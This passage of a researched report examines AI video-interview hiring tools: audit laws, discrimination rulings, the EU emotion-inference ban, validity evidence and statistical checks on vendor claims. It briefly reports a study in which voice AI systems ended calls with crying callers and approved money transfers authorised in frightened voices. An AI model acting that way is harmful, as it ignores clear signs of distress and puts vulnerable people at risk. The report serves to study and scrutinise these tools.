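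A tool cannot formally fail one of these audits. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 people involved in the audits, points out that the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a bad result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may then face claims under ordinary discrimination law. The law's supporters expected applicants and competitors to put pressure on employers whose published figures looked bad.

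The audit figures can also understate a disparity. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that counting people above the median misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. For example, white and Black candidates' scores in structured interviews differ by 0.23 standard deviations. With that gap, if 80 percent of applicants are white and the rest are Black, the median method gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.82, just above the benchmark. If the employer then selects only about the top tenth, the actual ratio is about 0.65. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

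### What 116 audits showed

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Part of this is probably noise. If 1,000 applicants were scored at random, a group of 20 would have a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. An audit with several small groups will therefore often include a low ratio even when the tool treats everyone alike, while random scores at a large employer will produce ratios close to 1.

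Missing data is a bigger difficulty. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these people far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

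These limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to that one group. With 50 known applicants, 25 of them selected, and 50 unknown, the group's selection rate could range from 0.25 to 0.75. If the most selected group has a rate of 0.5, the impact ratio could range from 0.5 to 1.5.

On that assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely, 70 percent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

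An audit may also contain little about the employer that publishes it, because several employers can pool their data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools with some identical results, apparently from the same analyses. A JetBlue applicant can't tell from the company's audit how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

### Who has to comply, and who checks

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer that describes the score as one factor among several can decide that it is exempt. Two employers using the same HireVue model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit.

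Violations are hard to detect because a missing audit may mean either that an employer has broken the law or that it has decided the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had been given no extra resources for enforcement, and had not received many complaints.

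New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, found one reason for the lack of complaints. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material.

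Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Those were probably the most important recommendations, because applicants usually have no way of knowing they were scored. Cunningham and Witt (2026) similarly warn employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that a structured review can find violations that individual complaints would miss.

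### Discrimination law

Ordinary discrimination law has more force than Local Law 144, because an employer can lose a case under it. It also addresses, indirectly, whether a tool works. If a test puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the employer generally has to show that the test is related to the job, a principle that the federal selection guidelines spell out in detail. A useless tool would therefore be hard to defend if it produced a large gap between groups, but the employer would never have to justify it under this rule if it produced no gap.

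California has explicitly applied this approach to software. Since October 2025, its employment rules have covered automated systems that make or help make decisions about applicants, and they list the analysis of facial expressions and voice in online interviews as an example. According to the rules, such analysis may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) adds that agencies deciding a complaint may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Separate California privacy rules on automated decisions take effect in January 2027.

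An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. An employer now violates the act if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally, or if it fails to tell people that it uses AI in decisions such as hiring. The state has not settled what the notice must contain. In May 2026 its human rights department proposed rules that would have required employers to name the product and the data it collects, but it withdrew them on 2 June. It had published no new draft by late August.

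Other states have moved towards disclosure or set a lower standard. Colorado repealed a 2024 law that would have required risk assessments and replaced it with narrower notice requirements, which take effect in January 2027. Connecticut will require notice from October 2027. Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the ban would not cover a vendor whose model had picked up a bias nobody noticed.

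These laws also protect disabled applicants, whom Local Law 144's audits leave out. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. It filed with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a HireVue interview, rejected her, and then advised her to practise "active listening". The ACLU argued that automated speech recognition makes more errors with deaf speakers and with some dialects, so these speakers would get lower scores when scoring is based on a transcript.

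Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in the interview. If so, the case is mainly about captions. Federal law bars the commission from publicising such charges, so it could close this one without announcing it.

Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit about another kind of hiring software, may affect video vendors too. A federal court has allowed applicants to sue Workday directly as the vendor of a screening tool. In May 2026 a judge in the case held that legal privilege may protect bias studies prepared for Workday's lawyers, but not the underlying data about how its tools perform. Applicants' lawyers could use a similar ruling to obtain the validity evidence that vendors have kept private.

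The plaintiffs in Kistler v. Eightfold AI, filed in January 2026, argue that a company that scores applicants is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau. If they win, applicants could see their reports and dispute errors, and the company would need reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. The accuracy duty was written for facts such as an unpaid debt, and it is unclear how an applicant would dispute a score such as 6 out of 10 for composure.

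### Bans in Massachusetts and the European Union

Massachusetts has banned employers from asking job applicants to take lie-detector tests since long before anyone sold automated interviews. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 19B* defines such a test broadly, to include any device or written examination whose results someone uses to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty of an individual".

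Brendan Baker, who applied for a supply chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021, argued that his HireVue interview met this definition. His *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) cited interview questions about integrity, a HireVue patent that named honesty as a competency an interview might cover, and a HireVue blog post saying that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection". It also alleged that HireVue sent videos to Affectiva to track expressions such as contempt and smirks. But by January 2021 only some of HireVue's older models still used facial analysis, so it is uncertain whether software analysed his face.

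CVS had left out a notice about lie detectors that the law requires on every job application. According to the law firm Verrill, the court held that applicants can sue over the missing notice, because without it Baker could not make an informed choice about the interview. CVS then reached a tentative settlement in July 2024, according to HR Dive (2024), and the terms are confidential. The settlement left open whether a scored video interview is a lie-detector test. If a court decides that it is, an employer won't be able to defend the interview by showing that it works. Other applicants have brought similar cases against employers since the CVS case.

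Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has forbidden companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education. The act's preamble says that such systems fall short on reliability, specificity and generalisability, three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their 2019 review. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

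The article does not mention job applicants. The European Commission's guidelines, published two days after the ban took effect, interpret "workplace" broadly to cover candidates during recruitment. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a vendor that ignored them would take a considerable risk.

The law makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission reads them narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use that exception to justify looking for likely thieves. The medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring of employees' stress. Neither exception would cover a company assessing how enthusiastic an applicant is.

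The guidelines apply the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as the face, the voice or the way someone types. Vendors can therefore avoid it by inferring enthusiasm from a transcript, even if that is no more accurate. Software may also detect movements, so it may record that a candidate smiled but not conclude that the candidate was happy.

HireVue's claims from 2019 illustrate what the ban covers. Judging from candidates' faces how excited they are about a task would now be illegal in the EU, because the act's preamble lists excitement as an emotion. A custom model that predicted sales directly from facial action units, without estimating any emotion, might be legal. So might a tool that infers conscientiousness from a face, since a lasting trait is not an emotion. The ban therefore covers inferring emotions, the step with the weakest scientific support, but may not cover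 products that skip that step.

Such products would come under another part of the act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk. Vendors must ensure that high-risk systems are appropriately accurate and state the level of accuracy in the instructions. This is the closest the EU comes to requiring vendors to prove validity, but depending on what counts as accuracy, a vendor could report only how closely its model matches trained raters. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment tools, to December 2027 at the latest. Its proposal left the ban on inferring emotions in place.

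National authorities enforce the ban, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. No fine under the ban was publicly known at the end of 2025.

Britain has not banned this analysis, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned about it. In October 2022 the office said it had yet to see any emotion analysis that met the requirements of data protection law, and told organisations to assess the risks before using it. In a 2024 report on recruitment software, it told vendors that a tool that was merely "better than random" was not accurate enough to be fair. Enforcing that standard would catch products that don't work, but the audits behind the report did not include emotion detection in video interviews.

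### A ban or a duty to prove validity

A ban is much easier to enforce than a requirement for a validity study. An inspector only has to find out what the software infers and from what. Judging a validity study takes data, time and a trained psychologist. New York's department could not reliably tell whether a published audit met the law, and checking a validity study is harder.

A ban also addresses objections that apply even if the software is accurate. Some people don't want an employer to read their feelings, and would object more if the software read them correctly. Asking for consent gives little protection to applicants who need the job, because it is hard for them to refuse.

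The case against a ban is that it would restrict the data vendors use without stopping their false claims. A vendor could drop the camera, infer the same emotions from the transcript, and still promise to find top performers without evidence. A ban would also prohibit facial analysis even if careful studies confirmed that it helps in jobs with a lot of customer contact, depriving employers and some good applicants of the benefit.

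A duty to prove validity would apply to every tool, whatever it measured. But it would have allowed HireVue's facial analysis unless it required separate proof for each source of data. Without that requirement, a vendor could prove that its whole product worked and keep a useless component in it indefinitely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a score based on words correlates 0.40 with performance and that adding facial data raises the variance explained by a quarter of a percentage point. An employer would need performance records for about 47 hires to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the whole score predicts performance. For the same chance of showing that the facial data adds anything, it would need about 2,600.

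The duty would also need rules about which outcomes count. A weak law would accept a study like HireVue's of flight attendants, which used the hiring decision itself as the outcome. Small employers could not run such studies, so they would depend on vendors' results from other firms and jobs.

For emotion inferred from faces, the ban seems the better rule at present. The evidence for the inference is weak, the one vendor that published a figure found almost no benefit, and employers lose very little by giving up the feature. That reasoning doesn't extend to automated interview scores in general, some of which probably predict performance. For those, a duty to prove validity would separate the good tools from the bad, but none of the American laws described here requires such proof unless someone first shows that a tool has disadvantaged a group.

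## What is used now, and where face and voice analysis continues

HireVue now scores only what candidates say. HireVue stated on its website in November 2026 that its software analyses the transcript of a video interview and ignores facial expressions, body language, background and tone of voice. Some other hiring companies have made similar changes, and since 2025 several have begun selling software that conducts the interview itself. The evidence for scoring words is better than it ever was for scoring faces, although much of it comes from HireVue.

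### From speech to a score

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes three steps in scoring an answer. An outside service, Rev.ai, transcribes the answer. A language model that HireVue trained further on interviews then converts the text into numbers that depend on context, so "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "withdraw cash from the bank". Finally, another model turns the numbers into a score for one competency, such as adaptability. HireVue trained this model on expert evaluators' ratings, as it did for its older standard assessments, so the score still predicts how an expert would rate the answer.

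On 30 September 2021, about a year and a half after it dropped face analysis, HireVue announced that it would phase out voice analysis too. Zuloaga (2021) wrote in *The latest leap in Hirevue’s assessment technology* that new models would no longer use speech inputs such as pauses and variation in tone. Older models would lose these inputs as they came up for review. If HireVue kept to its annual schedule, it had removed the last of them by about September 2022.

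Zuloaga gave the same reason she had given for dropping facial analysis, that the features added little to prediction, and again she gave no figures. She reported that the new models were almost 40 percent better at predicting competencies. But this meant that they agreed more closely with evaluators, and the update also improved transcription and the language model, so the gain is little evidence about the value of voice analysis.

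In February 2026, a page on an older HireVue help site still listed voice tone, facial expressions and eye movements among the things the assessment considers. On another page of the same site, HireVue wrote that the software scores only language. The first page is probably out of date, but a candidate who read it would have had good reason to worry that their facial expressions would affect their score.

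HireVue also explained on the second page that each score is a percentile among applicants for the same position, and that the bottom third appear in red by default. It wrote that customers often have the system advance or reject people automatically by colour band. On its main website, however, the company promises that recruiters always make the final decision. Recruiters may choose the settings, but that is different from reviewing an applicant's answers before rejecting them.

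### The evidence for scoring words alone

The most detailed study of transcript scoring, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, appeared in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2024, ten years after HireVue began selling automated scores. Four of the five researchers worked for HireVue. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues had 30 evaluators rate recordings of real applicants' answers, with at least two rating each answer. They then trained ridge regression models for 15 competencies to predict the average rating from the transcript.

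The models' scores correlated 0.66 with the ratings on average. This is close to the highest correlation that could be expected, 0.81, which is the square root of the ratings' reliability of about 0.66. The limit exists because a model cannot predict the evaluators' random errors. The evaluators had watched the videos, so appearance and voice could have influenced them, but a model given only the words reproduced most of their judgment.

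The 15 scores overlap heavily, so an employer who buys separate scores for composure, dependability and teamwork is partly buying the same information. Scores for different competencies correlated 0.58 on average, and the communication score correlated 0.74 with the others. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a large language model scored 117 people's written answers for four competencies, and those scores were also substantially correlated.

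Liff and colleagues also compared scores with the performance of 1,124 people at five organisations. At a healthcare company's call centre, for example, the measure of performance was customers' satisfaction with 259 agents, and at a manufacturer, supervisors rated maintenance workers after three months. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.29. These figures are uncorrected, so they should be compared with the uncorrected average of 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people.

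A correlation of 0.24 is about half the 0.47 that Landers reported from HireVue's earlier studies. HireVue promised "greater accuracy" than traditional human-led interviews in its 2025 statement. That may be true compared with unstructured interviews, but HireVue's own researchers found its assessments slightly less valid than structured interviews.

HireVue says on its website that candidates who score high are more than three times as likely to get high performance ratings. The company does not define "high" there, and the ratio depends greatly on the definition. If scores and performance follow a bell curve and correlate 0.24, people in the top third of scorers are 1.8 times as likely as those in the bottom third to be among the top third of performers. Under the same assumptions, people in the top tenth of scorers are 4.7 times as likely as those in the bottom tenth to be among the top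 tenth of performers.

Liff and colleagues had no record of the applicants' sex, race or age in the main sample, so to measure group differences they used software to guess these traits from images in the videos. The software was 99 percent accurate for gender, 87 percent for race or ethnicity and 91 percent for age. The scoring models did not receive this information. The largest disadvantage for any group on any competency was 0.14 standard deviations, which is small, though classification errors tend to make gaps look smaller than they are. An employer that selected only the top tenth on that competency would still narrowly break the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.78.

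Liff and colleagues left face and voice out of their study, so it does not compare words alone with words plus face and voice. They cited the larger group differences in the study by Booth and colleagues and the risk that applicants would object. They wrote that "a substantial body of evidence" on group differences, and on whether such features improve prediction beyond existing measures, should accumulate before anyone uses them in hiring. HireVue had sold facial analysis for more than five years without publishing any such evidence.

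There is independent evidence on using interviewees' words to assess cognitive ability. In a 2025 study of mock interviews, Hickman and colleagues found that adding voice and nonverbal behaviour to the words did not improve predictions of ability.

### An outside test of a commercial scorer

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested a commercial product on real applicants. The economists advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States in 2024, and both the product and professional recruiters scored 1,019 completed recorded interviews. They do not name the platform, but it is probably HireVue. The scorer they describe uses only transcripts and the same type of language model as HireVue's. They also say that most Fortune 100 companies use the platform, and they thank Josh Liff.

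A year later, they looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome rose when a score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome a year later | Software's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Employed, among those previously unemployed | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

The software predicted all three outcomes better than the recruiters did, even though the recruiters had heard or watched the applicants. But its scores explained only 2 percent of the variance in who found a new job, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. When Avery and colleagues put both scores in the same model, the software's advantage for the first two outcomes was only marginally significant.

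The results support the claim that a transcript contains useful information about employability, but they don't show how well people performed once they were hired. People who give good answers in one interview probably give good answers in others, which would help them get a job whether or not they went on to do it well. Some of these applicants may also have faced the same software again at another employer.

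Men made up 59 percent of those interviewed and 63 percent of the recruiters' shortlist, but only 42 percent of the software's top tenth. Avery and colleagues present this as a gain in diversity, but it also means that men reached that top tenth at about half the rate of women, well below the four-fifths threshold. The women may have given better answers, but an employer would need evidence of that to defend the result.

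Changing what the software scores does not make recorded interviews more attractive. Only 40 percent of applicants invited to record an interview completed it. Among those invited to a live video call, 68 percent took part, and among those who only had to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Those who dropped out included well-qualified applicants.

### Software that conducts the interview

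A spoken AI interviewer asks questions aloud and follows up on the answers. HireVue launched one on 18 June 2026, three months after announcing (HireVue, 2026) that it had bought the technology of a smaller company, Hireguide. Criteria Corp (2026), another seller of hiring tests, had announced its own version two days before the launch. According to SHRM, these products do not yet share a common design, and an analyst it interviewed called them "fundamentally different products". Evidence that one product works is therefore only weak evidence that another does.

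HireVue (2026) described its automated interviewer as available to every applicant at any hour. Employers can have it score the answers and rank the candidates for review. The company said the scoring guides came from "thousands of outcome studies", although it reports about 1,300 validation studies on its website. Nearly all of those studies must predate the product, and HireVue's recorded interviews had no follow-up questions, so the company cannot assume that the results apply to a conversational interview.

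The best evidence on AI interviewers comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a randomised experiment in the Philippines, run with a recruitment firm and about 70,000 applicants. The experiment covered 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some to an AI agent, and some could choose. In every group, human recruiters then assessed the interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

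Per applicant, the AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work and 17 percent more people still in the job after 30 days. The last two figures are almost the same, so people who started were about as likely to stay whether an AI or a person had interviewed them (1.17 / 1.18 is 0.99). On this measure, the firm found more acceptable workers among the same applicants, but not better ones. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of those hired.

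That result is valuable to a firm that struggles to fill vacancies. Jabarian and Henkel attribute it to more consistent interviews that brought out more relevant information, which fits the long record of structured interviews. The result does not support automated scoring, because people did the scoring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one kind of job.

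eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review these interviews. Applicants found the AI less natural, but nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked it, perhaps for convenience.

A live conversation gives software access to the voice again, but current systems make little use of it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four leading voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on calls where both words and delivery mattered. According to Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026), all four acted on the words. They ended calls with crying people who insisted that nothing was wrong, and approved money transfers that callers had authorised in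 frightened voices. An AI interviewer built on such a system would probably not mark someone down for sounding nervous, and a vendor that claims its interviewer detects enthusiasm in the voice would need to prove it.

### How far the retreat went

The largest withdrawal outside hiring came in June 2022, when Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face analysis service that inferred emotions and estimated age and gender. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Four years earlier, Microsoft had advertised the same emotions as universally recognisable. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, explained the change by citing the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of emotions and doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups.

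The withdrawal of Microsoft's emotion scores mattered to hiring because a small vendor could previously have paid Microsoft for them instead of building its own emotion model. But the service still located points on the face, and a determined developer could use those to train such a model.

SHRM reports that some hiring vendors stopped scoring facial expressions and vocal inflections to win back wary human resources managers. The assessment company SHL surveyed 1,600 human resources professionals, and only 12 percent said they used AI-based assessments.

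The withdrawal was incomplete, at least in what companies advertise. *How AI Hiring Tools Evaluate Your Voice, Facial Expression & Answers*, an article from the interview-preparation company Huru, describes tools that measure tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness to judge confidence and "emotional control". It names HireVue, BrainyBoss and Aptahire as users of such evaluations. The article is poor evidence about any of the three products, because HireVue's own account contradicts it and Huru benefits if the tests seem mysterious. It does show that job seekers are still being taught to perform for software that, in HireVue's case, no longer analyses their tone.

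It is unclear how many vendors still score faces or voices. The survey by Roemmich and colleagues dates from 2021, before Microsoft's change and the EU ban. Vendors can also stop using the word "emotion" but keep scoring "engagement" or personality from the same video.

### Personality from photographs

While vendors were withdrawing, some researchers found new evidence that faces carry information about personality. For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues collected about 31,000 photographs from 12,447 volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. They trained neural networks to predict the questionnaire scores from the photographs. The correlations between predicted and questionnaire scores averaged 0.24 and were highest for conscientiousness, at 0.36 for men and 0.34 for women.

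These results are much better than those Hickman and colleagues got from video interviews, where predictions of self-rated conscientiousness were close to useless. This may be partly because the sample was more than ten times larger.

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of model to the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with MBA degrees. The inferred traits predicted the rank of their business school, their pay, their seniority and how often they changed jobs. The traits correlated only modestly with grades and test scores, and added about as much to predictions of career outcomes as those measures did. The economists suggest that a photograph could be harder to fake than a questionnaire, but warn that using it in hiring raises concerns about discrimination and people's autonomy.

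The practical effect for an employer is small. If conscientiousness correlates 0.21 with job performance and a score based on a photograph correlates 0.36 with conscientiousness, a score that worked only through that trait would correlate about 0.08 with performance and explain less than 1 percent of the variance.

A link with pay also does not show a link with good work. Employers see applicants' faces, and if they prefer certain faces, people with those faces will earn more even when they are no better at the job. An employer using a model trained to find such faces would then repeat that preference. Photographs also reflect grooming, lighting and the choice of picture, which may depend on money or on knowing what recruiters like. To separate personality from these influences, researchers would need standardised photographs taken before hiring, and a measure of performance from someone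 who had not seen the person.

None of this shows that the products of 2014 to 2020 worked. They scored facial movements during an interview, and a still photograph provides no evidence about what those movements meant.

### Accents, transcription errors and coached answers

A candidate's voice can still affect the score after vocal features are dropped, because the software has to transcribe what the candidate says. HireVue's help site lists a "very strong accent" among the common causes of an unusable transcript. Leutner and colleagues explain that when the transcription software has very low confidence, the system gives no score and flags the interview for a person to review. The system still scores transcripts with a moderate number of errors.

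Zuloaga put the new service's error rate in single digits, compared with 20 to 25 percent a few years earlier. Someone who speaks for a minute and 45 seconds says perhaps 260 words, so a service with an error rate of 8 percent would get about 21 of them wrong, down from 50 or more. Zuloaga also wrote that the service was highly accurate for non-native speakers, but did not give their error rate. The overall rate can be in single digits even if some candidates have a much higher one. For example, if nine in ten candidates have an error rate of 6 percent and the tenth has 20 percent, the overall rate is 7.4 percent.

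Transcription errors do more damage in a live AI interview than in a recorded one, where they affect only the score. The AI interviewer may also ask its next question about something the candidate never said. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed AI interviewers that conduct research surveys and counted real-time transcription errors and uneven follow-up questions among their weaknesses.

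Even accurate transcripts can mislead, because candidates can prepare their answers. HireVue argues that its language model is harder to game than older software because it analyzes the meaning of an answer, not particular words. That should work against candidates who recite keywords, but not against those who fluently describe a project that never happened.

Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes a study of hundreds of online job seekers by researchers at the University of Georgia and three other universities. Candidates exaggerated considerably more when they knew that AI would assess their recorded answers. The AI tool scored exaggerators as highly as people who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower marks.

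The exaggeration fell to the level found with human evaluators when the researchers told candidates what the AI would assess. The disclosed criteria included facial expressions as well as keywords and job-related abilities, so disclosure worked even when some criteria were of doubtful value. Candidates apparently exaggerate partly because they don't know how the software will assess them. Employers can easily tell them, although candidates who know the criteria may also find them easier to satisfy.

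Language models make preparation easier still. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Both scored a generic CV written by ChatGPT above one written by a person, even though the ChatGPT version named no employers or universities. The platforms also gave different scores to identical CVs, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough that they could have meant an interview or a rejection. The tests used CVs, but a candidate can just as easily read a generated answer aloud to a webcam. HireVue says it uses fraud detection to flag suspicious cases for further review.

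Analysing applicants' words has some of the same problems as analysing their faces. A model can learn evaluators' prejudices from a transcript, and Liff and colleagues acknowledge that word use can reveal a person's sex, age, race and education. But an employer can check a claim about a past project by asking for details or calling a former manager, and can explain to a rejected applicant why their answer fell short.

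## How such a claim can be checked before use

An employer can check a vendor's claims just as it can check a candidate's. Most of the methods are old, and some take only minutes. It makes sense to start with the cheapest, because a product that fails a cheap check doesn't need an expensive study. The table lists seven checks in rough order of cost.

| Check | What it takes | Who could have run it, 2014 to 2019 |
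|---|---|---|
| State what the score measures | An afternoon | Vendor, or anyone who asked |
| Repeat the measurement | About 100 people and two weeks | Vendor or employer |
| Change something irrelevant | Old recordings and editing software | Vendor, employer, or an outsider with an account |
| Compare with an established measure | About 200 people and a questionnaire | Vendor, employer, or researchers with access |
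| Predict a later outcome | Hundreds of hires and up to a year | Vendor with its customers, or a large employer |
| Remove one input | Hundreds or thousands of hires' records | Vendor |
| Repeat by group | Enough people in each group | Vendor or large employer |

### Checks that need no performance records

A vendor should be able to say what its score measures in terms that evidence could contradict. "Predicts first-year sales among applicants for shop jobs" meets that standard, but HireVue's aim of getting to "the essence of a human being" does not. A vendor fails this check if it can't name a trait or an outcome, or if its account changes with the audience. An employer could have asked for this statement in writing before signing a contract. An outsider could have compared a vendor's advertisements with its statements to journalists. In Precire's case, that comparison would have raised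 the question of whether the software analysed voices at all.

The simplest way to check whether the scores are repeatable is to submit the same file twice. If the scores differ, the vendor has to explain why. A harder test is to record the same people again a week or two later. A common minimum for the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.7. With 100 volunteers, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.79, which is precise enough to identify a poor product. An employer could have asked its own staff to volunteer. HireVue presumably had thousands of repeat applicants on file and didn't need volunteers.

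A tester can check stability by darkening 200 old recordings or replacing their backgrounds, then scoring the original and altered versions. Even if the scores correlate at 0.95, about 22 of every 100 people in the top tenth on one version would miss it on the other. The tester should decide beforehand how many successful candidates may lose their places, perhaps 10 in 100, and treat anything above that as failure. The Bavarian journalists who put a bookshelf behind a candidate in 2021 ran a small version of this test, and they could have done the same with any product on sale in 2015.

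When a vendor claims to measure a trait, its scores need to be compared with an established measure. The tester gives about 200 applicants a standard personality questionnaire along with the interview. A conscientiousness score fails if it barely correlates with the questionnaire's conscientiousness scale, or if it correlates more strongly with another trait. If the correlation is 0.10 with 200 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, and even the top of that range is too low for the two to be measuring much the same thing. The questionnaire could be inaccurate, but the vendor would then need other evidence that its score measures conscientiousness. A vendor that claims only to predict performance can skip this check, but its case then depends entirely on how well its scores predict performance.

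### Predicting later performance

To test a prediction, the vendor stops adjusting its model and scores a new set of applicants whose data was not used to train it. The employer hires as it did before, without showing recruiters the scores. Supervisors must not see them either, because a manager who knows that a new employee scored badly may rate that person's work lower. Months later, someone compares the new employees' scores with their sales, error rates or supervisors' ratings.

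The product fails if the study was large enough to detect a useful correlation but found none. It also fails, for practical purposes, if it predicts less well than a structured interview that costs about the same.

How large is large enough? Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real correlation (80 percent power) while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed to detect a correlation r is then roughly

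n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80 percent power. For a correlation of 0.10, z is 0.1003 and the study needs about 780 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 takes about 190 people, and 0.30 takes 85. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the required sample.

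Significant results from small studies can also mislead. With 60 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, any study of that size with a significant positive result will overstate it by a factor of at least about 2.5. A vendor that runs many small studies and publishes only the significant ones can make its evidence look misleadingly strong without falsifying any data.

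Hilton or Unilever could have run an adequate study using data on its own hires. Outsiders could not get performance records, but if they had the scores, they could have looked up applicants' later careers on LinkedIn, as Avery and colleagues eventually did.

### Employers see the performance only of people they hired

An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. If it hired by the score, the people it can study all have fairly high scores. This range restriction lowers the correlation between scores and job performance, so a product that predicts performance well can appear to predict it poorly.

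The figures in the table apply when the score correlates 0.30 with performance among all applicants, the employer hires strictly by that score, and both scores and performance follow a bell curve.

| Share of applicants hired | Correlation among those hired | Hires needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 85 |
| Top 66 percent | 0.21 | about 180 |
| Top half | 0.19 | about 220 |
| Top tenth | 0.13 | about 475 |

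Most employers combine the score with other information, which can make the distortion worse. Suppose an interviewer's rating also correlates 0.30 with performance and is unrelated to the software's score. The employer adds the two together and hires the top tenth. Anyone hired with a low software score must have impressed the interviewer, so low scorers among the hires are unusually good in other ways. Among the hires, the correlation between the software's score and performance drops to about 0.07.

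Statisticians can undo some of this. If r is the correlation among the hires, and u is the standard deviation of their scores divided by that of all applicants, the estimate for all applicants is

r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²)).

For the top tenth, u is 0.41, and the formula turns 0.13 back into 0.30. But it assumes that the employer selected only on the score. It also magnifies errors, so if chance shifts the correlation among the hires by 0.05, the corrected figure moves by about 0.11.

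A better remedy for range restriction is to leave the scores out of hiring decisions while the study runs. Nguyen and Gatica-Perez went further and hired all 62 of their applicants, though they measured only impressions. Predicting who gets hired, as HireVue did with flight attendants, also avoids the problem, but it shows only how well the scores agree with recruiters' decisions.

### Removing the face and repeating by group

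A prediction study can succeed when the face contributes nothing, so the vendor also has to compare models trained with and without facial data. The sample needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (1 − R²) / ΔR²,

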